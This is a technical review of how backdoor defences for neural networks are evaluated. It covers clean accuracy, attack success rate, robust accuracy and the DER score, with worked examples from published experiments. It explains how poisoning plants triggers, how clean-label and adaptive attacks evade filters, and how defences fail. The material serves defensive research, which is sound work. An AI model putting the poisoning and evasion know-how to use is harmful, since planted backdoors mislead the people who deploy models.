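# Metrics and diagnostics for evaluating backdoor defences in neural networks

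## Backdoors, defences and what an evaluation must decide

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden rule that an attacker trains into it. The network handles ordinary inputs correctly, but gives the output the attacker chose when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed how this could happen to people who outsource a network's training or download a ready-made one. One of the paper's networks recognised US road signs about as accurately as a network trained without a backdoor, but it classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the image included a small sticker.

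The usual check on a new model, measuring its accuracy on held-out data, does not reveal a backdoor. In the same authors' experiments with handwritten digits, the backdoored networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of the honest network, so a user who tested only on held-out images would have had no reason to reject them. For the same reason, accuracy on clean images cannot show whether a defence has removed a backdoor. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and concluded that differences in how researchers test them make a fair comparison nearly impossible.

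### How poisoning plants a backdoor

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including bird, cat and truck. It has 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class, and 10,000 test images. An attacker who can alter some of the training images can plant a backdoor without interfering with the training process. The victim trains on the whole set in the normal way, and the model learns the backdoor from the altered images.

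Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) reproduced the original attack on this dataset in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. The trigger is a black-and-white patch of 3×3 pixels in a corner of the image. The attacker adds it to a few randomly chosen training images, called poisoned samples, and changes their labels to a target class, such as "bird". Seventy-five poisoned samples were enough to plant a working backdoor. The poisoning rate, which is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered, was therefore 0.15%. At test time, the attacker adds the same patch to a picture of a truck, and the network classifies this triggered input as a bird.

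The backdoor works because the patch is a very reliable clue to the target class. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, put a trigger on images that belonged to none of a traffic-sign classifier's classes, and the backdoored network still assigned at least 98.7% of them to the target class. They also took all their poisoned samples from a single class (200 images, or 0.5% of the training set), and the network still assigned more than half of the triggered images from all classes to the target. The network had learned the trigger more or less separately from the object in the picture.

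Dirty-label poisoning, such as relabelling a truck as a bird, leaves visibly wrong labels in the training set. Tsipras and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set containing 100 poisoned samples by how badly each image fitted its label. The 300 worst-fitting images included about 20 of the poisoned ones, all plainly mislabelled. Clean-label poisoning avoids this by altering only images that are already correctly labelled, in this case real birds. Simply adding the trigger patch to them hardly works, because the network can recognise a bird without it. Even with a quarter of the target class poisoned, only one class out of ten passed a 50% attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the network assigns to the target class. When Tsipras and colleagues made the images slightly harder to recognise before adding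 the patch, 75 poisoned images were enough for half the classes to pass 50%.

Poisoning rates for clean-label attacks need checking, because authors may report the share of one class rather than of the whole training set. Six per cent of one CIFAR-10 class is 0.6% of the training set. The size of the target class also limits the rate. In CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, poisoning every image of the target class poisons only 1% of the training set, as Abad and colleagues point out, so clean-label and dirty-label attacks cannot be compared at a 5% rate on that dataset.

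Backdoors also differ in which inputs they affect. The backdoor in the bird example is source-agnostic, meaning that the patch makes the network classify an image of any class as the target. A source-specific backdoor responds only when the trigger appears on images of certain classes. Tang and colleagues built one in which 97% of triggered images from the source class were classified as the target, against 12.1% from other classes. An evaluator who averaged over all classes would get a figure near the lower number and might wrongly conclude that a defence had worked. In an all-to-all backdoor, the target depends on the input's original class, so the evaluator has to score each input against the label the attacker's rule assigns to it. Gu and colleagues, for example, trained a network to classify each triggered digit as the next one up, and it did so for over 99% of triggered images.

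### What a defence delivers

Surveys usually sort defences by when they act. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) lists four stages: before, during and after training, and at inference. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) separates defences that work on data from those that work on models, and *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) adds the defender's aim and access as criteria. In *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark with 32 implemented defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) also record each method's inputs and outputs. The output matters most to an evaluator because it determines what can be measured.

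Some defences produce a filtered training set. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) train a network on the suspect data and find the direction in which its internal activations vary most across all images with a given label. They remove the images that lie far out along that direction and train a new network on the rest. An evaluator can count how many poisoned and clean samples the filter removed, and can separately test the retrained network for the backdoor. A filter that catches most of the poisoned samples can still fail to prevent the backdoor, because 75 poisoned samples remaining out of several thousand may be enough to plant it again.

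Other methods train on the poisoned data but change the training so that the network does not learn the backdoor. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) relies on the observation that the network fits poisoned samples faster than clean ones. It sets aside the samples whose loss, the measure of training error, falls fastest, and later trains the network to get them wrong. *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues, describes ABL and eight more defences in a paragraph each. A method like ABL does not start from a backdoored model, so to see what it prevented, the evaluator must train a second network on the same poisoned data without the defence.

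A repair method takes a finished model that may contain a backdoor and returns an altered one. The simplest is fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a small set of clean images (5% of the training data in BackdoorBench). Fine-pruning first removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, assuming that the backdoor uses them, and then fine-tunes to recover accuracy. The model can be compared directly before and after repair, which may partly explain why these methods are so common. Abad and colleagues put nearly 60% of the defences they reviewed in the post-training group.

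Some defences instead produce a verdict on the model. Neural Cleanse searches, for each class, for the smallest pattern that would make the model assign all images to that class. If one class needs a far smaller pattern than the rest, the method flags the model as backdoored. Each verdict is either right or wrong, so the evaluator needs a collection of models, some of them clean, to obtain an error rate. Neural Cleanse also repairs the models it flags, so failed detection can affect the repair results. When Wu and colleagues repeated it with five random seeds, the detection step was very unstable. ASR fell sharply where detection succeeded and stayed high where it failed, so an average over the five runs doesn't describe any of them.

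The remaining defences leave the model unchanged and screen its inputs. STRIP flags inputs for which the model's predictions have abnormally low entropy, meaning that they are unusually confident. Februus locates the image region that drove the prediction and removes it if it looks like a trigger. Because the model still has its backdoor, testing it without the filter would show no benefit. An evaluation should instead measure how many triggered inputs the filter stops and how many clean inputs it stops by mistake. For a method like Februus, it should also check whether the image is classified correctly after the region is removed.

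### Three models and two kinds of test input

When a defence produces a model, the basic experiment compares three networks of the same design. The clean reference model is trained normally on unpoisoned data, the backdoored model is trained normally on poisoned data, and the defended model is the output of the method under test. Each network classifies the original test images and a second set of copies with the trigger added. In the bird example, the second set would hold 9,000 images because it leaves out pictures of birds, which a model can classify as "bird" whether or not the trigger affects it.

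Tran and colleagues ran this comparison on CIFAR-10 with as few as 250 poisoned samples. Networks classified about 92–93% of the original test images correctly whether they were trained on clean or poisoned data. On triggered images, the backdoored networks gave the attacker's label around 90% of the time. After filtering and retraining, their misclassification rate on triggered images was within 1% of the clean reference model's.

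An evaluation should test the clean reference model on triggered images too, because a trigger can lower accuracy even when there is no backdoor. In the road-sign experiments of Gu and colleagues, the clean network had 90.0% accuracy on clean signs but 82.0% on signs with a yellow square added, because the square gets in the way. A network with a backdoor that turned triggered signs into random wrong ones had 1.3% accuracy on signs with the square. A defence that raised this figure to 82% would have undone the whole effect of the backdoor, but an evaluator who expected 90% would wrongly mark it down.

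The reference model must also share the defended model's architecture. Wu and colleagues report clean accuracies of 92.09%, 93.65% and 96.56% on CIFAR-10 for three common architectures after ordinary training. The differences between them are as large as the accuracy losses that many defences cause.

The experiment should also include a run that applies the defence where there is no backdoor. Most models that a deployer checks will presumably be clean, and the three-way comparison does not show whether the defence damages them. Abad and colleagues recommend that every paper report this case, but most of the papers they reviewed did not discuss it.

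### What the evaluator knows and the deployer does not

All of these measurements depend on the trigger. The evaluator planted the backdoor, so they know the trigger and can make as many triggered inputs as the test requires. Someone deploying a downloaded model usually does not know what the trigger looks like, which class is the target or whether there is a backdoor at all. They can realistically have a modest amount of clean data, which Tang and colleagues assume to be between 1% and 10% of the size of the training set.

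An evaluation therefore measures something the deployer could never measure, which is legitimate as long as the defence doesn't use the evaluator's knowledge. That knowledge can easily leak into the defence. The filter proposed by Tran and colleagues needs an upper bound on the number of poisoned samples, and an evaluator can supply an excellent one. Tran and colleagues also report results for one layer of the network because the method removed the most poisoned images there on average. Only someone who already knows which images are poisoned can choose a layer that way.

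Sometimes evaluators deliberately help the defence. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) gave the same filter the identity of the poisoned class and a set of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and set it to flag 135. In most trials, it flagged none of the poisoned images. This is strong evidence against the filter in that setting, because it failed even with help that no deployer would have. A success with that help would have been much weaker evidence in its favour.

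The choice of settings raises the same problem less visibly. Wu and colleagues kept each method's settings fixed rather than searching for the best ones for each defence against each attack, partly because the search would take a lot of computation and partly because nobody in practice would know how to choose them. The results probably understate what some defences can do when an expert tunes them, but they are closer to what a deployer would get.

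### Feature vectors

Many defences, and all the plots that researchers use to inspect them, look inside the network. A network processes an image in layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, its activations. The list at a chosen layer is the feature vector of that image. The usual choice is the last layer before the output. In the notation of Tang and colleagues the whole network is

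F(x) = softmax(L(R(x))),

where x is the image, R(x) the feature vector, L the final layer, which computes one score per class, and softmax the function that turns those scores into probabilities. In the digit network of Gu and colleagues the layer before the output has 512 units, so each image becomes a point in a space of 512 dimensions.

Backdoors often leave traces in this space. In the road-sign network, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last layer that scans the image for local patterns) were active only when the trigger was present. Tran and colleagues' method failed to find the poisoned samples from raw pixels but succeeded at many of the later layers. Poisoned and clean samples may not always form distinct groups among the feature vectors, and Tang and colleagues designed their source-specific backdoor to blur the difference. Any statement about features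 holds for one layer of one network, so readers need to know which layer a paper used.

### Four questions

*Does the model still classify ordinary images correctly?* A network that labelled every image "cat" would have an ASR of zero for the target "bird", but it would be useless. Clean accuracy (CA), the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly, would reveal this failure. Abad and colleagues found that only about 48% of defence papers at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences reported CA, while about 65% and 80% reported ASR.

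Attack success rate (ASR) measures how often the trigger used by the evaluator still makes the model predict the attacker's target class. It doesn't measure whether the model classifies the remaining triggered inputs correctly. For example, if the target class is "airplane" and the defended model labels a triggered image of a truck as a ship, ASR counts the attack as a failure even though the prediction is wrong.

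A network can perform well on a clean test set while a backdoor mechanism remains in its weights. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for US signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than an equivalent network without a backdoor. With the trigger present, it fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the equivalent network, and the neurons that had responded to the trigger in the original network still did so.

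A defence that works on one dataset may fail on another. More than 73% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed had been tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, an even easier dataset of handwritten digits. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes and over a million images. When the reviewers tested a selection of defences themselves, Neural Attention Distillation, a variant of fine-tuning, had the best overall results on CIFAR-100 but badly damaged accuracy on ImageNet-1K. Only Metasift, which acts before training, worked reasonably well on ImageNet-1K, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 1% or less and clean accuracy (CA) between roughly 66% and 80%. Against a clean-label attack on CIFAR-100, it kept ASR low only by reducing CA to below 10%.

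## Clean accuracy, attack success rate and scores that combine them

Clean accuracy (CA) and attack success rate (ASR) are simple proportions, but papers differ in which images they count and which model they compare with. These choices can change a result by ten percentage points or more.

Let x be a test image with true label y, and let x′ be the same image with the trigger added. Let t be the target class and f(x) the label the model predicts for x.

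### Clean accuracy and its baseline

CA = (test images with f(x) = y) / (all test images)

Many papers write ACC instead of CA. A CA of 85% means little by itself because some datasets are harder than others, so evaluations should measure how much the defence lowered CA. Most papers measure this drop from the CA of the backdoored model, which the attack may already have lowered. Abad and colleagues report that VGG-19, a common image network, averaged 72.44% on CIFAR-100 after clean training and 51.65% after poisoning with WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image. A defence that kept CA at 51.65% would show no loss relative to the backdoored model but would still be about 21 points below the clean model. For ViT-B/16, a transformer, the gap under the same attack was only half a point. Evaluations should report the drop from both models, since nobody can tell in advance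 whether an attack will lower CA much.

CA is also an average over classes, so it can hide a serious fault in a defended model. Suppose the model never outputs the target class, so its ASR is zero. If the test set is balanced and the model was 93% accurate in every class before the defence, its CA falls by 9.3 points on a ten-class dataset, which an evaluator would notice, but by only 0.93 points on a dataset with a hundred classes. Accuracy on the target class falls from 93% to zero in both cases, so it is worth reporting separately.

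### Which triggered images count towards ASR

ASR = (triggered images with y ≠ t and f(x′) = t) / (triggered images with y ≠ t)

The condition y ≠ t leaves out images of the target class, such as the birds in the earlier example.

Including target-class images in the attack success rate produces a false alarm even for a model with no backdoor. Suppose a clean model has 95% accuracy on 10,000 test images in ten equal classes, its errors spread evenly over the wrong classes, and the trigger has no effect on it. The model correctly assigns 950 of the 1,000 target-class images to the target. It misclassifies 450 of the other 9,000 images, and one ninth of those, 50 images, are assigned to the target class. The measured attack success rate is therefore 10% with the target-class images included and about 0.6% without them.

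- With target-class images included, ASR = (950 + 50) / 10,000 = 10.0%.
- With target-class images excluded, ASR = 50 / 9,000 = 0.56%.

For C equal classes and accuracy a, the inclusive figure for a clean model is 1/C, however accurate the model is. The exclusive figure is (1 − a)/(C − 1). The error is therefore largest with few classes. It is 50% with two classes, 10% with ten and 1% with a hundred.

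Including target-class images in the ASR matters most when the true ASR is low, which is the range where defences compete. If a backdoored model sends every triggered image to the target class, the ASR is 100% with or without them. But suppose a defended model has a true ASR of 5% and still recognises 95% of triggered target-class images. If those images make up 10% of the test set, the inclusive count gives 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 95 = 14%, almost three times the true rate.

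Published definitions do not always make clear whether ASR includes images that already belong to the target class. *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines backdoor risk only over images from non-target classes. Abad and colleagues define ASR as the number of backdoor activations divided by the number of triggered inputs, and *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the percentage of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's class. Either wording could include or exclude target-class images. If ASR levels off near 10% for every good defence on a ten-class dataset, that suggests the count includes them.

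A defended model should still recognise birds that carry the trigger, so the excluded images are still useful for testing. Low accuracy on them when the trigger is added would reveal a defence that has only taught the network to avoid the target class whenever it detects the trigger.

### Source-specific and all-to-all backdoors

For a source-specific backdoor, ASR should be measured only on triggered images from the source classes, because including other classes lowers the result. Tang and colleagues report rates of 97% on the source class and 12.1% elsewhere. In a balanced ten-class test set with one source class and one target class, pooling the nine non-target classes would give an ASR of (97 + 8 × 12.1) / 9 = 21.5%.

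The rate on the other classes is worth reporting separately because it measures how specific the backdoor is and can change under a defence. If a repair lowers the source-class rate from 97% to 40% but raises the rate on other classes from 12% to 30%, the pooled average can rise even though the original attack is much weaker.

For an all-to-all backdoor, the formula compares the prediction with T(y), the label that the attacker's rule assigns to an image of class y:

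ASR = (triggered images with f(x′) = T(y)) / (all triggered images)

Zhu and colleagues use the rule T(y) = (y + 1) mod C, which moves each label up by one and sends the last class to the first. No image has its own label as its target, so no images need to be excluded from the ASR. If an evaluator scored a perfect attack of this kind against one fixed label, the ASR on ten classes would be only 11.1%, because only one of the nine other classes maps to that label.

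All-to-all attacks often start from a lower ASR than single-target attacks. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the patch attack BadNets reached an ASR of 93.79% with one target and 74.42% with ten. This is probably because the network has to recognise the original class before it can shift the label, so its ordinary mistakes also lower the ASR. The difference affects any score that depends on the starting ASR, even though it has nothing to do with robustness.

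For a model that generates text, the evaluator first has to decide what counts as the attacker's output, because there is no fixed list of labels as there is in classification.

### The floor under ASR

The right target for a defence's ASR is the ASR of the clean reference model, not zero. The clean model has no backdoor but still misclassifies some triggered images as the target class. In the example above its ASR is 0.56%, so a defence that lowers a backdoored model's ASR to 0.56% has removed the whole increase in ASR that the backdoor caused.

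The floor can be much higher when the trigger resembles the target class or distorts the image towards it. AdvDoor, one of the attacks that Abad and colleagues tested, uses a universal adversarial perturbation as its trigger. This is a fixed pattern optimised to change a network's predictions on many images, so it may push a clean model towards the target too. If the clean reference model's ASR is 15%, a defended model at 16% has almost no backdoor effect left to remove, but if the floor is 0.56%, the same 16% means that a substantial effect remains.

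Authors seldom report the attack success rate (ASR) of models trained without poison. Abad and colleagues mark it as not applicable in their table of undefended models, but they do report it for defended ones. On CIFAR-100 it ranged from 0.0% to 0.8%, about what you would expect from errors scattered across a hundred classes.

Their ImageNet-1K runs show that ASR can be badly misleading without CA. After Neural Attention Distillation, unpoisoned models had an average ASR of 50.0% and a CA of 0.1%, which is chance level for a thousand classes. A network that gives every image the same label has an ASR of 100% if that label is the target and 0% otherwise, so the average would be 50% if half of the runs had collapsed onto the target class. For the same reason, an ASR below the floor shouldn't count as extra success, since it more often means that the model has stopped predicting the target label.

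### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy (RA) counts the triggered images that the model classifies correctly, which ASR leaves open:

RA = (triggered images with y ≠ t and f(x′) = y) / (triggered images with y ≠ t)

The denominator is the same as for ASR, and each triggered image must receive the target label, its true label or some other wrong label. The three shares therefore sum to one:

ASR + RA + other wrong class = 1

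Suppose a defended model is tested on 9,000 triggered images. It assigns 180 to the target class (an ASR of 2%), classifies 5,400 correctly (an RA of 60%) and puts the other 3,420 (38%) in other wrong classes. The attacker has lost control over the output, but the model still misclassifies 40% of the triggered images. That may be enough for an attacker who wants a road-sign classifier to miss stop signs and does not care which sign it reports instead.

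RA also needs a reference value, and the clean reference model provides a ceiling, as it did for the road signs with a yellow square. Suppose the defended model has an RA of 60%. If the clean reference model classifies only 62% of the triggered images correctly, the defence has recovered nearly all the accuracy it could. If the clean reference model classifies 92% correctly, the defended model is 32 points short, and either the defence damaged the network or part of the trigger's effect survives.

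Some recent defences explicitly try to recover the true label, but their main results tables omit RA. Zhu and colleagues insert one small trainable layer into a backdoored network and train it with three loss terms. The first keeps clean images correctly classified. The second is −log(1 − s_T), where s_T is the probability of the estimated target class on a perturbed image. It falls whenever s_T falls, regardless of which other class gains the probability. The third raises the probability of the true label on perturbed images. The second and third terms correspond closely to ASR and RA, but the main results include only CA, ASR and a combined score.

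An ablation in the same paper shows why the omission matters. With the true-label term removed, the layer still reduced ASR to 2.06% against a low-frequency trigger and to 1.25% against Trojan, an attack with an optimised patch. Training only to push predictions away from the suspected target was therefore enough to produce a low ASR, but those figures don't measure how many of the images were classified correctly. Iwahana and colleagues likewise fine-tune their network so that shifted feature vectors keep their correct label, and also evaluate with CA, ASR and the combined score.

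RA is indispensable for defences that alter the input. *BDFirewall* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cleans each image before it reaches a model that the user cannot inspect. It cuts out and repaints visible patches, separates blended patterns from the picture, and disrupts faint triggers with a little noise that it then removes. Any of these steps can destroy the object along with the trigger, which would give a low ASR but a useless image, so the paper also reports accuracy on triggered images, which it calls PA. It claims that, compared with earlier methods of the same kind, it lowers ASR by 33.25% and raises PA by 29.64% on average. If both figures are percentage points over the same images, about 3.6 points of the reduction in ASR came from images that were then assigned to other wrong classes, and the rest from images that were then classified correctly.

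### The defence effectiveness rating

Tables with two or three columns for every attack are hard to rank, so many papers add a combined score. The defence effectiveness rating (DER), which Zhu and colleagues credit to the paper that introduced the fine-tuning defence FT-SAM, is

DER = [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in CA) + 1] / 2

DER measures both falls from the backdoored model to the defended model, as proportions. It lies between 0 and 1, although papers often multiply it by 100. The score is 0.5 for a defence that changes nothing and 1 for a defence that cuts ASR from 100% to zero without reducing CA.

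The formula circulates with errors, so it is worth checking against published results. Iwahana and colleagues, who call the score "Defense Efficacy Rate", print it with the falls in ASR and CA swapped and the 1 inside the wrong bracket. In their experiment with FT-SAM against BadNets, ASR fell from 100% to 2.78% and CA from 93.81% to 92.85%. The formula above gives (0.9722 − 0.0096 + 1) / 2 = 0.9813, which matches their table. Their printed version would give −0.98, which is outside the range they state for the score. The formula above also matches Zhu and colleagues' results. For example, fine-pruning against single-target BadNets lowered ASR from 93.79% to 0.84% and CA by 0.05 points, and the table shows a score of 96.45.

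#### Equal weight for unequal harms

DER gives a point of CA and a point of ASR equal weight. A defence that cuts ASR from 100% to 5% and CA from 93% to 83% scores (0.95 − 0.10 + 1) / 2 = 0.925. A defence that cuts ASR from 100% to 15% and leaves CA unchanged also scores (0.85 + 1) / 2 = 0.925. An operator is unlikely to consider these equally good, because losing ten points of CA means one more mistake in every ten ordinary images, even if no attacker ever appears.

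How rare attacks would have to be for this to matter is easy to work out. Let q be the share of inputs that carry the trigger, and let a successful attack cost k times as much as an ordinary error. The expected harm per input is then proportional to

(1 − q) × (fall in CA) + q × k × ASR

The two terms have equal weight only if k = (1 − q)/q. If half of all inputs carry the trigger, k must be 1. If one input in a thousand does, k must be 999, meaning that a successful attack does 999 times as much harm as an ordinary error. That could well be true for a face-recognition lock and false for a photo album, so a fixed equal weighting cannot suit both.

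#### Credit for a broken model

A network that labels every image "cat" when the attacker's target class is "bird" has a CA of 10% on ten balanced classes and an ASR of zero. If a defence produces this network from a backdoored model with a CA of 93% and an ASR of 100%, its DER is (1 − 0.83 + 1) / 2 = 0.585. That is higher than the score for leaving the backdoored model alone, even though the backdoored model classified most ordinary images correctly.

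If the network collapses onto the target label instead, the score drops to about 0.085. Iwahana and colleagues' results seem to contain such a case. After a pruning method called CLP processed a CIFAR-10 model with a WaNet backdoor, CA was 10.23%, ASR 100% and DER 8.41 on the 100-point scale. A network that always outputs the target label would produce these figures. Two equally useless models can thus differ by 0.5 in DER because they collapsed onto different labels.

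DER also does not include RA. A defence that lowers ASR from 100% to 2% with no loss of CA has a DER of 0.99, whether it classifies 60% or 92% of triggered images correctly.

The max(0, …) terms discard further information. If a defence raises ASR, the increase counts as zero. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a pruning method labelled EP raised ASR from 74.28% to 77.36% against an attack designed to hide in the feature space. Its DER of 49.58 reflects only a 0.85-point loss of CA. Gains in CA also count as zero, so a defence that repaired the damage WaNet did to VGG-19 would not get a higher score for doing so.

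#### A ceiling that depends on the attack

ASR cannot fall by more than its starting value, so the highest possible DER is (1 + starting ASR) / 2. If an attack starts with an ASR of 76.5%, even a perfect defence gets a DER of only 0.88.

Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show this effect. The all-to-all BadNets attack had an ASR of 74.42% before any defence, so the highest possible score against it was 87.2. FT-SAM achieved an almost ideal outcome, reducing the ASR to 1.03% and losing 0.02 points of CA, and it scored 86.68. Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU), which fine-tunes the network on adversarial examples, lost more than 20 points of CA against the low-frequency attack but scored 88.12, higher than any defence could score against all-to-all BadNets.

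Within one table, this does not change the ranking of defences by their average, provided that every method was tested on the same backdoored models, because each average loses the same amount. It does distort comparisons between averages from different sets of attacks. Across Zhu and colleagues' ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the starting ASR averaged 93.56%, so a perfect defence would average 96.8. On GTSRB, a dataset of German road signs, it would average 98.1. Their best method scored 95.88 on CIFAR-10 and 97.90 on GTSRB, and well over half of that difference comes from the higher maximum on GTSRB. Missing results also distort comparisons, since a method that crashed on the attacks with the lowest starting ASRs will have a higher average than an equally effective one that completed them all.

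Weak attacks can make DER nearly meaningless. On MNIST, AdvDoor reached an ASR of only 2.7% to 5.9% in Abad and colleagues' undefended models. A perfect defence against it would have a DER of only 0.51 to 0.53, and a low ASR after the defence would not show that the defence worked. Abad and colleagues found that many papers omit the attack's success without a defence, so readers cannot detect the problem. Excluding attacks that never worked is safer than dividing the fall in ASR by the starting ASR, which would remove the ceiling on DER but make random fluctuation look like a large effect for an attack that starts at 5%.

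### Collapse and leakage in practice

Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results at a 0.5% poisoning rate include a clear example of each basic failure. These results are averages over several attacks and network architectures.

| Defence | ASR (%) | CA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIBD | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| BadExpert | 66.8 | 81.0 |

AIBD, a repair method that builds on adversarial attacks, achieved a perfect ASR, but its model misclassified more than 96% of ordinary images. CA was only 3.6% even when the training data contained no poison, so poisoning did not cause the collapse. At a poisoning rate of 20%, ASR rose to 23.1% while CA stayed at about 3%.

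BadExpert, which is designed to detect triggered inputs, preserved CA but let two thirds of the attacks through. As the poisoning rate rose to 20%, its CA stayed between 80% and 82% while its ASR climbed to 98.7%. AIBD would rank first on ASR alone, and BadExpert on CA alone.

DER does not separate AIBD and BadExpert well. Averaged over attacks and architectures, the undefended CIFAR-100 models had a CA of about 75% and an ASR of about 74%. From that baseline, AIBD would score roughly 0.51 and BadExpert roughly 0.53. These are estimates, because the baseline is not specific to the 0.5% rate and BadExpert's higher CA suggests that the averages cover different runs. Both scores are close to 0.5, which a defence gets for doing nothing, and a reader cannot tell from either score whether the classifier is ruined or the backdoor still works.

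### Pass marks, accuracy budgets and plots

A pass mark replaces the score with a yes or no, so a defence succeeds against an attack if the final ASR is below, say, 20%. The share of attacks that a defence passes is easy to understand, and it gives an attack that starts at 75% ASR the same weight as one that starts at 100%. The pass mark must also require a minimum CA, or AIBD would pass.

The main weakness is that the limit is arbitrary. In Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, fine-pruning left an ASR of 20.27% against one attack, 21.32% against another and 67.73% against Trojan. It passes against seven of the ten attacks with a limit of 20%, but raising the limit to 22% would make that nine. A 20% limit is also generous, at 36 times the floor of 0.56% in the earlier example. At that rate, an attacker who can try five images has a 67% chance that at least one works, if attempts succeed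 independently.

A pass mark should apply to each attack separately, not to an average across attacks. i-BAU, which fine-tunes a network to resist perturbations that work across many images, had an average ASR of 11.51% on GTSRB, but its ASR was 96.39% against the Blended attack, whose trigger is a faint overlay on the whole image.

With an accuracy budget, the evaluator decides how much CA a defence may lose, perhaps two points, and then ranks the methods within that limit by ASR. This suits a deployer, who can measure CA but not ASR. If the methods have a strength setting, the evaluator can also adjust each one until they all lose the same amount of CA, and then compare their ASR. The budget must be large enough to measure. With 500 clean images and a CA near 93%, the standard error is about 1.1 points, so if the limit were half a point, chance would mostly decide which methods met it.

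The choice between DER and a budget can change which defence ranks first. The figures below are Zhu and colleagues' averages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10 for six existing defences. The undefended models averaged 92.96% CA and 93.56% ASR.

| Defence | CA lost (points) | ASR after defence (%) | DER (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 0.01 | 37.19 | 78.09 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.52 | 13.05 | 89.98 |
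| Neural Cleanse | 0.65 | 47.95 | 72.48 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 1.02 | 25.38 | 83.56 |
| EP | 1.51 | 32.21 | 80.07 |
| i-BAU | 4.27 | 6.59 | 91.35 |

i-BAU ranks first by DER. A two-point budget for CA loss rules it out and puts fine-pruning first, while a five-point budget puts i-BAU first again. All three rankings are valid, but they depend on how much a point of CA is worth, which a budget makes explicit.

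Plotting CA against ASR allows defences to be compared before choosing how to weight the two measures. Fine-pruning has higher CA and lower ASR than Neural Cleanse, Neural Attention Distillation and EP, so on these averages it beats them under any weighting. The choice among the remaining three, Adversarial Neuron Pruning, fine-pruning and i-BAU, depends on the application. But a plot doesn't produce a ranking, and it becomes crowded with thirty defences.

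The plot is most useful with one point per run rather than one per defence. Fine-pruning's result against Trojan would then appear far from its other results, and a collapsed model would appear at the low end of the CA axis whatever its ASR. Adding the undefended and clean reference models shows where each defence started and where it should have ended.

Plots can also show how a defence's results change as conditions get harder. Zhu and colleagues reduced the clean data given to one version of their defence from 5% of the training set to 0.1%, which is 50 images on CIFAR-10. Averaged over seven attacks, ASR changed only slightly, from 1.42% to 1.16%, but CA fell from 91.67% to 86.07%. On the plot, the defence would move along the CA axis with almost no change in height. A second panel with RA in place of ASR would show whether accuracy on triggered images fell at the same rate as CA.

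## Choosing attacks, data and repeat runs for a fair comparison

Even with the right measures, the outcome of an evaluation depends on its attacks, data and settings, which the people who propose a defence usually choose themselves. Abad and colleagues recorded these choices for the 183 papers in their survey, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. Researchers tested most defences on three datasets and one to three types of network, against one to five attacks. Papers reported CA less often than ASR, and many left out other basic checks. About 58% considered an attacker who knows the defence and tries to get around it, only nine papers measured how well the attack was hidden, and about 5% reported run time.

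The same team then ran more than 3,000 experiments with 15 defences (16 by the abstract's count), five attacks and four architectures on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. The study covers only images and a small fraction of the published defences. It also has no single threat model (a fixed set of assumptions about what the attacker and the defender can see and change). It tests methods that control all of training alongside methods that only receive a finished model, so the results are better evidence of where defences fail than of which one is best.

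### Attacks that differ in kind

Testing a defence on five attacks that all put a visible patch on mislabelled images is little more informative than testing it on one. BadNets and Blended were the most common attacks in the reviewed papers, and none of the five most used attacks is newer than 2021. A more informative set would include dirty-label and clean-label poisoning, patches and triggers that cover the whole image, and attacks that leave traces in different places.

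*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measured the traces that ten attacks leave in the image, the feature vectors and the network's weights. No type of attack left small traces in all three. WaNet's warping, for example, hardly changes the image but can still show up inside the network. Abad and colleagues list Grond, a clean-label attack, as stealthy in all three places. Tajalli and colleagues found that it left small traces in the weights, but they rated clean-label attacks as the most conspicuous group in the image. An attack's reputation for stealth is therefore an unreliable guide, and an evaluator who needs a hidden attack should measure its traces in their own set-up.

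The attack also has to work when there is no defence. In experiments by Abad and colleagues, AdvDoor's average ASR without a defence was at least 95% on CIFAR-100 but below 0.1% on ImageNet-1K. The ASR of Narcissus, a clean-label attack, fell from between 47% and 84% on CIFAR-100 to below 2% on ImageNet-1K. Only three of the five attacks could therefore test a defence on ImageNet-1K, the largest dataset.

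An evaluation should include simple attacks, because a defence that stops a sophisticated attack may miss a crude one. BadNets, a simple attack, still had an ASR of 93.8% on CIFAR-100 after Compatibility Clustering filtered the training data.

An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack to evade it. Testing against such an attacker matters because most defences rely on some regularity in existing attacks, which an informed attacker can try to remove. In *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran this test on their own defence, ASD. ASD separates poisoned from clean samples by how far their loss falls during training, so they optimised a trigger to make the two kinds of sample behave alike. The attack had an ASR of 99.8% without a defence and 1.4% against ASD.

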